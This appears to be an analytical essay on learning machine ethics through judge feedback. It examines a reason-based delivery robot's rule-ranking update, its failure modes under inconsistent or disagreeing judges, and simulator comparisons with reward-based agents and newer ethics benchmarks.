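Checking the requirement also takes little computation. Ten facts on each side can form more than a million pairs of opposing reasons, but Canavotto proves that the number of comparisons need only grow with the number of past decisions. With 100 decisions for each side, the check needs at most 300 comparisons. However, the model does not apply directly to robots, because a court chooses between two sides, while a robot can have many duties at once.

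### How a consistent judge can cause a loop

Working through the update by hand shows that it can fail even if the judge never contradicts an earlier correction. Neither Baum and colleagues nor Dargasz discusses this failure.

Let δ3 now be the rule "if an ambulance needs the shore road, keep the road clear". The judge ranks δ2 above δ1, and δ3 above δ2 because the ambulance may be carrying several injured people. The robot has all three rules but no rankings.

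1. Someone on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person, and an ambulance is coming along the shore road. Keeping the road clear is compatible with both waiting and rescuing. The robot happens to draw {δ1, δ3}, so it waits beside the road.
2. The judge objects that it should have rescued the drowning person. The robot ranks δ2 above δ1, as the judge intended, but also above δ3, which is the reverse of the judge's view.
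3. Later, the quickest way to another drowning person runs along the road, and an ambulance is coming. The robot follows δ2 and blocks it.
4. The judge objects that it should have kept the road clear. The robot ranks δ3 above δ2, and the earlier ranking of δ2 above δ3 remains.

The order now contains a loop, so when δ2 and δ3 next conflict, the robot recognises neither duty and carries on with its delivery. The judge can object again, but the robot was not following any rule, so the algorithm has no rule to rank below the one the judge cites. Later corrections about these two rules cannot remove the loop, because the algorithm only adds rankings. The robot's behaviour after step 4 therefore contradicts Dargasz's claim that the update guarantees agreement with past feedback in all future situations with the same morally relevant facts.

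Two rules are enough to produce the loop if the judge ranks not pushing first. Suppose the robot knows only δ1, the duty not to push, and ignores someone drowning within reach of the northern shore while another person is on the bridge. The judge's correction adds δ2, the duty to rescue, and ranks it above δ1 although the duties did not conflict, as in the earlier case of the swimmer the camera missed. In the next dilemma the robot therefore pushes someone, and the judge objects again, completing the loop. The robot would have avoided the unwarranted ranking if it had learned δ2 while the bridge was empty. Dargasz's judge put rescue first, so that judge would have wanted this ranking anyway.

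### Repairing the update

The most direct repair is to rank the cited rule above only those rules the agent followed whose duties conflicted with it at the time. In step 2, this places δ2 above δ1 and leaves the ranking of δ3 unchanged. In the two-rule case, it adds no ranking until the dilemma arises.

If the judge has a complete ranking without loops, the repaired update never adds a ranking the judge would reject. Suppose the judge cites δ while the robot is following δ′, and the two duties conflict. If the judge ranked δ′ above δ, then δ′ would defeat δ in the judge's reasoning, and the judge would not have cited δ. The judge must therefore rank δ above δ′. Every ranking the robot learns is part of the judge's order, which has no loops, so the robot's order has none either.

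The number of corrections is also limited. If all conflicts are between two duties, each correction that changes anything adds at least one rule or ranking, so for n rules there can be at most n + n(n − 1)/2 such corrections, which is 3 for two rules and 55 for ten.

The narrower update seems to lose little. Dargasz describes a robot with separate rules for rescuing people, animals and living beings in general. When an animal is drowning nearby and a person is drowning further away, the robot fails to go to the person first, as it should. One correction then ranks the rule about people above the other two. Both of those rules conflict with it here, so the narrower update would learn the same two rankings.

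The argument assumes that the robot and the judge agree on which duties conflict. They can disagree if they understand a duty differently, as Dargasz's robot and judge did about staying off an occupied bridge. A robot also cannot tell what conflicts with a new duty until it has learned how to fulfil that duty. It could store the scene and work out the ranking later, or the judge could name the reason that was outweighed, as in "you should have rescued her, because she was drowning, even though he was on the bridge". People already talk like this, so giving the extra information would not be much of a burden.

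The method needs a further repair to handle judges who change their minds. Dargasz suggests that if a robot's behaviour keeps turning out badly, the judge may rethink the ranking and pass the revision on through feedback. But if the judge taught the robot to rank rescue above not pushing and now wants the reverse, the new feedback would only create a loop in the ranking. Dargasz's program is described as adjusting its stored rankings, so it may overwrite old ones, but the published algorithm does not overwrite them.

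Overwriting the old ranking works if the robot learned it directly. But the robot may have inferred that δ3 ranks above δ1 from two other rankings, δ3 above δ2 and δ2 above δ1. If the judge now puts δ1 above δ3, the robot must drop at least one of those two, and it would have to ask which, because the correction does not determine this. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) make a similar criticism of earlier work on planning, which they think ignored the fact that norms change.

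### Who may judge

Knoks and Slavkovik complain that reinforcement learning researchers usually let people train an agent or give it feedback without asking whether the process is appropriate or the information suitable. Requiring a reason with each correction helps because others can inspect and dispute the reason, but it does not show that the person who gave the correction was entitled to decide.

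Dargasz's example of a judge is a group of the system's stakeholders. For a delivery robot, that could include the company that profits from fast deliveries. Dargasz suggests that judges could eventually teach the robot when its task should come before a moral duty. For instance, if people in the river cannot climb out but are in no danger, the robot should presumably deliver a package on its way to them. That seems reasonable, but a company with the same power could teach the robot that punctuality matters more than someone's life.

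Dargasz has two worries about letting the public decide. Public feedback may reflect vague intuitions, and builders who rest a robot's legitimacy only on popular approval implicitly commit themselves to ethical relativism, the view that what is right depends on what people accept. Builders can avoid this commitment by letting a majority decide because that is a fair way to settle a dispute, while still accepting that the majority may be wrong, just as courts bind later courts without claiming to be infallible. The worry about vague intuitions is more serious, and Dargasz proposes bringing in ethicists as experts. They could notice missing facts and contradictions, but they would not settle the dilemma on the bridge, since moral philosophers disagree about it too.

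Dargasz also proposes starting the robot with some reasons and rankings that a wide range of ethical theories support. The website Machine Ethics describes a related method that starts from cases where people generally agree on the better action and derives a principle from them. In the bridge case, almost everyone agrees that both B and D matter, but people disagree about which matters more. A builder could therefore install δ1 and δ2 and leave their ranking to the judge.

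This seems clearly better than starting with nothing, because nobody has to be pushed or left to drown for the robot to learn to avoid both. If the labels are right, it also prevents the loop between δ1 and δ2, because a robot that has both rules follows both whenever it can. It does not prevent the loop with the ambulance, which arose even though the robot already had all three rules.

### When judges disagree

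Suppose two judges take turns correcting the robot, and one ranks rescuing people above not pushing them while the other ranks the duties the opposite way. Once each has corrected the robot in the dilemma, it has both rankings and recognises neither duty. If its delivery route crosses the bridge, it may push one person into the river and leave the other to drown. Although the judges disagree about which duty comes first, both would object to this result of the update. The narrower update does not help, because the duties really do conflict.

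When two rules each outrank the other, a simple safeguard is to treat them as unranked. The robot then picks one duty at random and fulfils at least that one. This limits the harm but leaves the disagreement unresolved.

Dargasz points to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences or votes into one decision, for ways to reach agreement and decide who should judge. But voting on each correction does not guarantee a usable ranking. Suppose three judges rank the rules about pushing (δ1), rescue (δ2) and the ambulance (δ3) as follows.

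| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | δ3 | δ2 | δ1 |
| Ben | δ2 | δ1 | δ3 |
| Carla | δ1 | δ3 | δ2 |

Anna and Carla outvote Ben to put δ3 above δ2. Anna and Ben put δ2 above δ1, and Ben and Carla put δ1 above δ3. Each judge's ranking is consistent, but the majority's ranking is circular, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

With only these three rankings, the update of Baum and colleagues would still let the robot settle any conflict between two of the duties. If all three conflicted with one another, it would recognise none of them. Dargasz's version does worse, because it adds every ranking that follows from the others. Since δ3 ranks above δ2 and δ2 above δ1, it also ranks δ3 above δ1, although the majority voted for the opposite. By the same reasoning, every rule ends up above every other, so when any two duties conflict, the robot recognises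 neither.

The judges could instead reject any correction that would complete a loop. If the first two votes put δ3 above δ2 and δ2 above δ1, the robot would keep that order and disregard a third vote putting δ1 above δ3. If the vote on δ1 and δ3 had come earlier, the final order would have been different. The robot's priorities would therefore depend on the order in which the emergencies happened, which is hard to justify to someone it doesn't rescue from the river.

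Voting on complete rankings avoids this dependence on timing, but somebody still has to choose the voting method and decide who votes. These are moral choices as well, such as whether people who cross the bridge every day should get more say than the company's customers. A voting procedure can make such choices public, which is a good reason to have one.

### Does a programmed judge bring back a fixed morality?

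The design was supposed to spare builders from writing a complete moral code in advance, and Dargasz concedes that a programmed judge is in tension with this aim. A builder who already has the judge's rules could copy them into the robot, which would take no training episodes and could not introduce loops.

The programmed judge is still useful for testing the learning procedure, because the experimenter knows what the robot should learn. It would also be sensible preparation for using human judges, whose corrections are slower and less predictable. But the robot's success with a programmed judge is not evidence that the approach can work without a moral code.

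If people replaced the program, two judges with very different moral views could teach the robot different rules and rankings, within the limits set by the labels and the trained networks.

Baum and colleagues also plan to explore deriving feedback automatically from a higher-level moral principle or theory. Doing so would bring back a fixed morality more thoroughly than a short list of rules does. If the principle were utilitarian, the robot would still explain its rescues by saying that people were drowning, but it would have learned its rules and rankings from utilitarianism.

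## Testing the agent in small dilemma worlds

Dargasz tested the reason-based bridge robot in a simulator and compared it with a reward-based agent, trained by the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues on a single reward that combines task points and moral points. In the main test, the reward-based agent rescued more people and pushed nobody into the river, while the reason-based robot pushed 44 people in. This result counts less against the reason-based design than it seems to, because it depends heavily on how the simulator works and what the scores count.

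### Building a bridge world

The simulator uses Gymnasium, a standard Python toolkit for reinforcement learning. A designer builds a world by making six choices:

1. **The map.** It is a grid of land, water and bridge fields, with one to three bridges between the two shores. One land field is the delivery point.
2. **The people.** Each bridge can have one person who crosses it along a fixed path, and one more person can stroll along the southern shore. Others can stand still anywhere.
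3. **The danger spots.** These are land or bridge fields where people may fall into the water, with a probability the designer sets.
4. **The consequences.** The designer sets the chance that a collision pushes someone off a bridge, and how long people survive in the water.
5. **What the robot can see.** By default, its observations leave out how long each swimmer has left. The designer can add this information, or limit the robot's view to a small window.
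6. **The starting positions.** These can be fixed, random or set by hand.

The main test world is a 7 by 7 grid with one bridge. The delivery point is at the western end of the southern shore, and the danger spot is near the eastern end. One person crosses the bridge while another walks toward the danger spot. Everyone who reaches the spot falls into the water, every collision on the bridge pushes someone off, and people in the water drown after 15 steps. An episode ends when the robot delivers its package or after 100 steps.

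Starting the robot in random positions tests it in a variety of scenes but rarely produces the dilemma on the bridge, which came up 44 times in 1,000 episodes. Dargasz also started episodes in the dilemma itself to study the robot's choice directly, as in the runs with random drowning times.

### Five counts

Dargasz reports five numbers for each set of 1,000 test episodes.

| Count | What it records |
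|---|---|
| Deliveries | how often the robot reached the delivery point |
| Pushes | how often it pushed someone into the water |
| Rescues | how often it cleared the water of people |
| Episodes needing a rescue | episodes in which at least one person fell or was pushed in |
| Detected conflicts | how often the robot found that it could not meet both duties |

These counts can only be interpreted together. For example, 600 rescues is perfect if 600 episodes needed one, but poor if 900 did. A robot that puts rescue first should push people only when its duties conflict, so more pushes than conflicts would mean something has gone wrong.

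The rescue count follows the rescue reward, so saving two people together counts the same as saving one. An episode can contain more than one rescue if people fall in at different times.

### Few shared tests

In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for work published before January 2024 and narrowed 605 results to a few dozen papers. They found that very few test settings had been used by more than one team. Most teams compared their agent with one that had no ethics, which is easy to beat, instead of with another ethical design.

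The only tests that had become well established were about sharing resources fairly among several agents. Grids with forbidden areas were also common, but Vishwanath and colleagues often found it hard to see what made them tests of ethics in particular. They call systematic benchmarking an open problem.

Several of the reviewed papers, all by the same team, use the public civility game, the garbage game for which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculated an ethical weight. The game has a moral constraint (do not hit the other agent) and a moral goal (use the bin), but using the bin satisfies both duties, so the agent never has to choose between them.

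The bridge world adds that choice. Dargasz's experiments are also unusual in comparing two ethical designs in the same world.

### A thousand trips

Both agents trained in the main world with random starting positions. The results over 1,000 test episodes were:

| | Reason-based agent | Reward-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes needing a rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
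| Pushes | 44 | 0 |
| Detected conflicts | 44 | does not apply |

The reason-based robot did what its judge had taught it. It rescued someone in every episode that needed a rescue, and there were 44 pushes and 44 conflicts. The guard network estimated a high risk for every move onto an occupied bridge field, which supports the conclusion that every push happened during a conflict, although the equal totals alone do not prove it.

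The reward-based agent rescued people more often because it had learned where the person would fall into the water. It walked to the danger spot, waited for the accident, pulled the person out and then delivered its package. The reason-based agent had no duty to rescue until someone was in the water, so it carried on with its task and often delivered the package first.

Each episode ends at delivery, so the score of 631 out of 631 excludes anyone who would have fallen into the river afterwards. If both tests drew their starting positions in the same way, there were about 243 further episodes in which the stroller was on course to fall after the reason-based robot had finished. A real delivery robot would still be near the river at that point and might be the only one able to help.

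On the bridge, the reward-based agent waited for the person to move and then went to the swimmer. Dargasz explains that the agent loses a full point for a push but very little for a one-step delay, and that it had learned there was enough time.

### Is this overfitting?

Dargasz accepts that the reward-based agent looks better on these numbers, but argues that it overfitted by learning the drowning time and the danger spot, which are specific to one simulation and would mislead it elsewhere. The reason-based agent's ranking could not depend on the drowning time because its judge did not know it.

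This argument is weak when applied to the waiting, because the rewards would have discouraged pushing whatever the drowning time was. Suppose the agent pushes someone now and completes the rescue five steps later. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Dargasz used, the moral reward is

−1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ −0.41.

Letting the swimmer drown earns 0, which is better than pushing. The agent trained with an ethical weight of 3.45, which turns the loss of 0.41 into a loss of 1.41, and a delivery is worth at most 1. The agent would therefore not push even if the swimmer had no time left. The swimmers survived the wait because they take a long time to drown, but the agent did not need to learn this in order to wait.

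The judge taught the reason-based robot to rank rescue above not pushing, while the other agent's rewards ranked not pushing above a single rescue. This difference in priorities probably explains most of the gap between 44 pushes and none. A fairer test would teach the reason-based robot the reverse ranking. It should then wait too, and would probably still reach the swimmers in time. Dargasz had already programmed judges with other priorities, but these experiments used only the one that puts rescue first.

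The time a swimmer takes to drown would have mattered if the reward for rescues had been larger. With a reward of 5 points per rescue, pushing through would earn about 1.95 points and waiting one step about 2.66, so the agent would wait if the swimmer could survive the delay and push through otherwise. An agent trained that way could make a fatal mistake in a river where people drown faster, and the criticism that it had overfit would be fair.

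The charge is more convincing for the danger spot. An agent that waits at one field is no use if people fall in somewhere else, and it delays its delivery needlessly. But lifeguards also station themselves where people tend to get into trouble, and a robot that learns that people keep falling through a broken railing has learned something useful. Whether anticipating accidents is a mistake depends on whether the pattern continues where the robot will work.

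A more serious problem is that the agent earns a point for pulling someone out at the danger spot but nothing for keeping them from falling in. If it could warn the stroller, it would earn less by doing so.

### One step from the goal

The minimum ethical weight depends strongly on where the robot may start. When every episode began with the robot in the north-western corner and the people at the start of their paths, the algorithm returned a minimum of 0.53. When all states were considered, the minimum rose to 3.56. The state that required this higher weight had the robot one step from the delivery point, with people drowning behind it. A weight of 0.6 could pass every test from the usual start and still let the robot leave people to drown when it starts in another state.

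Even the calculated minimum weight of 3.56 is an estimate. The bridge world has too many states to list by hand, so Dargasz collected them by sampling random positions and moves, and a state the sample missed could require a higher weight. The weight used in training, 3.45, was also slightly below the calculated minimum, so the mathematical guarantee did not cover this agent, although the agent missed no rescues in the test.

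Another world tests whether a moral duty should always come before the task. Two bridges and the two shores form a loop, and someone is stuck in the water but cannot drown. The shortest way to this person follows the northern shore, while a slightly longer way along the southern shore passes the delivery point. Both agents took the northern route, although nobody was in danger.

For the reason-based robot, this follows from the design. The reward-based agent's choice is harder to interpret because delivery ended its episodes, so delivering first would have meant never making the rescue. When it started next to the delivery point, it walked around that field to avoid ending the episode. Dargasz attributes this detour to the training setup, but the same setup also affects the choice of route. In theory the agent should choose the northern route anyway, since the ethically optimal policy rescues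 as early as possible, but this test could not confirm it.

### Moving the danger

To see how well the agents adapt, Dargasz trained them in one world and then changed it. In the first experiment, the danger spot moved from the southern shore to the right-hand bridge of a map with two bridges.

| | Reason-based agent: rescues / episodes needing one | Reward-based agent: rescues / episodes needing one |
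|---|---|---|
| Original danger spot | 536 / 537 | 877 / 877 |
| New spot, before retraining | 99 / 396 | 61 / 791 |
| New spot, after retraining | 417 / 396 | 817 / 817 |

Both agents did badly at first. The reason-based robot still recognised its duty to rescue, because its rules did not depend on where people fell, but its rescue network kept sending it to the old danger spot. Dargasz's claim that the reason-based design inherently avoids overfitting to where duties arise therefore holds for the rules but not for the network that carries them out.

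The reason-based agent was easier to repair than the reward-based one. Dargasz replaced only its rescue network, training the new one for 7,000 episodes. The reward-based agent needed its ethical weight raised from 1.95 to 2.2 and had to relearn all its behaviour.

In the second experiment, a stationary person blocked one of two bridges. Both agents trained with the person on the left bridge, and then the person was moved to the right one.

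| Agent | What Dargasz retrained | Deliveries | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based | nothing | 1,000 | 438 |
| Reason-based | guard network | 586 | 0 |
| Reason-based | guard and task networks | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reward-based | nothing | 477 | 195 |
| Reward-based | the whole agent, with a new weight | 1,000 | 0 |

The guard network had been trained only with someone on the left bridge, so it treated the right one as safe. Retraining the guard stopped the pushes, but the task network still tried to cross there, and in many episodes the robot went into the water. The task network had to be retrained with the new guard in place, for the same reason it originally had to be trained with the shield on.

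Having separate parts is useful when only one of them needs to change. It is less useful when the parts depend on each other, and Dargasz expects that it may be difficult to work out which ones to retrain. Dargasz also notes that training on a sufficiently varied set of worlds could have prepared the networks for both changes, so these experiments are better evidence about repair than about generalisation.

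### A larger map

Dargasz also tried a 9 by 9 map with three bridges and four moving people. The reason-based robot made all 1,000 deliveries and performed 568 rescues in the 577 episodes that needed one. It detected 40 conflicts and pushed 40 people. Its networks needed more training than before, including 100,000 single steps for the guard.

Dargasz stopped the calculation of the ethical weight when it passed a two-hour limit, so there is no reward-based result to compare. This is a real drawback, since the map was only slightly larger. But two hours is short for a calculation that a designer runs once per world, and Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues let theirs run for longer. A designer could also skip the calculation and train the agent with a guessed weight, but that weight would not be guaranteed.

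### How much weight the results can bear

Dargasz designed the worlds, which all belong to one family, as well as the labels, the rewards and the judge. The judge was a program, so the experiments do not test whether people could teach the robot. In the main test, the agents faced the same world they had trained in.

The reason-based robot's rescue and task networks trained for 3,000 episodes each, while the reward-based agent trained for 30,000. The reason-based robot also used convolutional networks, which suit grids and images, while the reward-based agent used plain feedforward ones. This difference probably matters little for the main result, since each agent did almost exactly what its rules or rewards called for. It could matter more in the transfer tests, where the type of network may affect how well an agent copes with a changed map.

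Dargasz reports one trained agent for each setup, without repeated training runs or error bars. Over a thousand episodes, chance variation in the counts is small, about 13 either way for 44 pushes. But the results do not show whether a second agent, trained the same way from a different random start, would behave similarly. Small differences between counts therefore mean little, though the drop from 536 rescues to 99 is too large to dismiss.

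Some of the record-keeping is also unclear. The number of episodes needing a rescue at the new danger spot is exactly 396 before and after retraining, although the robot behaved very differently. The appendix lists a 9 by 9 map for the runs with random outcomes, but the main text describes those runs as using the original world with only chance added.

### Newer tests

Two sets of experiments from 2026 have better statistics, though neither tests a reason-based agent. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) uses Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and looks for food. In one task, killing harmless animals such as cows counts as a violation, and the agent can grow plants instead. The researchers trained every agent for a billion steps with the same kind of network, repeated each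 run with three random seeds, and tested them all in a world that counts every kill and never ends an episode because of one.

They argue that averages hide the cases that matter. A robot that pushes one person on each of ten trips has the same average as one that pushes ten people on one trip and nobody on the other nine, but the nine good trips do not help those ten people. The following methods had similar game scores but differed in their worst episodes.

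| Training method | Game score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty for each kill | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Penalty adjusted to reach a target average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Limit of one kill applied to each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The third agent received a running total of its score and kills. To check whether this information explained its success, Singh and colleagues gave the same information to an agent with a fixed penalty. That agent's worst episodes were about as bad as those of similar agents without the information, so the third agent succeeded because of its limit. Dargasz's comparison has no such control.

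A limit of one kill is still a strange moral standard. The third agent killed an animal in about half of its episodes, and a delivery robot that was allowed to push one person per trip would be unacceptable. With stricter settings, all the methods brought kills close to zero and lost a similar amount of game score, so the choice of method mattered mainly when some violations were allowed. It also matters to repeat the training, because in a different task, which limits how much wood the agent may harvest, one of the three runs of an agent with a fixed penalty collapsed.

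*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the shared tests that the field lacks. The benchmark has 98 problems based on the trolley dilemma, set on grids where an agent can pull levers or push people. The designer ranks the moral norms, and the benchmark combines how well an agent follows each one into a single score between 0 and 1, separate from the task reward.

In one scenario, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley so that it kills three, or push one person in front of it to save the five. Suppose "do not harm anyone by pushing" ranks above "minimise deaths". The benchmark's example setting gives the higher norm a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1.

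| Action | Deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 200 / 201 ≈ 0.995 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 200.4 / 201 ≈ 0.997 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.8 / 201 ≈ 0.004 |

The large weight keeps the ranking strict, but saving two lives then raises the score by only 0.002, so someone comparing averages could easily miss that an agent never touches the lever.

An agent can also score high without responding to anything. In a scenario where the agent may sacrifice itself, an agent that moved at random scored 0.955, compared with 0.849 for one trained with a safe reinforcement learning method and 0.192 for one trained only on the task. Rosen and colleagues found that an agent whose reward subtracted a penalty for moral violations did best in every scenario, which gives some support to the reward-based approach. The benchmark cannot represent dilemmas in which two norms have equal force, because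 it requires norms to be strictly ranked.

### What scores miss and what inspection adds

The random agent's 0.955 illustrates a general problem with judging morality by results. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish a right action from a fitting response, which is a response to the considerations that actually matter. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, while someone who donates the same amount to look good does not, even though the money does just as much good. Similarly, a robot that has merely learned to visit a certain field can get the same rescue count as one that responds to drowning people, as long as people keep falling in at that field.

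Scores also mix moral judgement with skill. After the danger spot moved, retraining raised the reason-based robot's rescues from 99 to 417 without changing its rules or priorities. The same problem occurs outside grid worlds. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* cites an analysis which found that most AI safety benchmarks track general capability instead of measuring safety separately.

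Dargasz's simulator therefore includes a tool that displays the robot's reasoning as a graph. Circles represent facts and duties, and lines represent the rules that connect them. Facts that hold and binding duties are red, the others are blue, and the priority order appears as text. With a person on the bridge in front of the robot, the display marked φ_C as binding and the robot waited. With someone in the water, it marked φ_R and the robot went to help. In the dilemma, it marked only φ_R as binding.

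The display makes faults easier to locate than in the reward-based agent, which has no such record to inspect. A robot that makes 99 rescues in 396 episodes may lack the rule about drowning people, or it may be unable to find its way to them. If the graph shows δ2 in place and φ_R in red while the robot walks to the wrong field, the fault is in the rescue network.

But the graph shows only the robot's reasoning. While the robot was pushing people off the right-hand bridge, the graph would have shown B as true and φ_C as binding throughout, and an inspector who looked only at the graph would have approved. The counts exposed the fault, because they showed that the robot had pushed 438 people without detecting a single conflict. A test needs to both inspect the rules and measure the results, since each method caught a failure that the other would have missed.

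Dargasz suggests combining them in an Ethical Turing Test, in which people assess whether a machine's decisions are ethically adequate. Critics object that the usual version treats the machine as a black box. Showing evaluators the machine's reasons would answer that objection and let them judge the rule, the ranking and the route separately. Dargasz recognises that the test again relies on feedback from a moral judge, so the dispute over who may teach the robot also applies to who may evaluate it.
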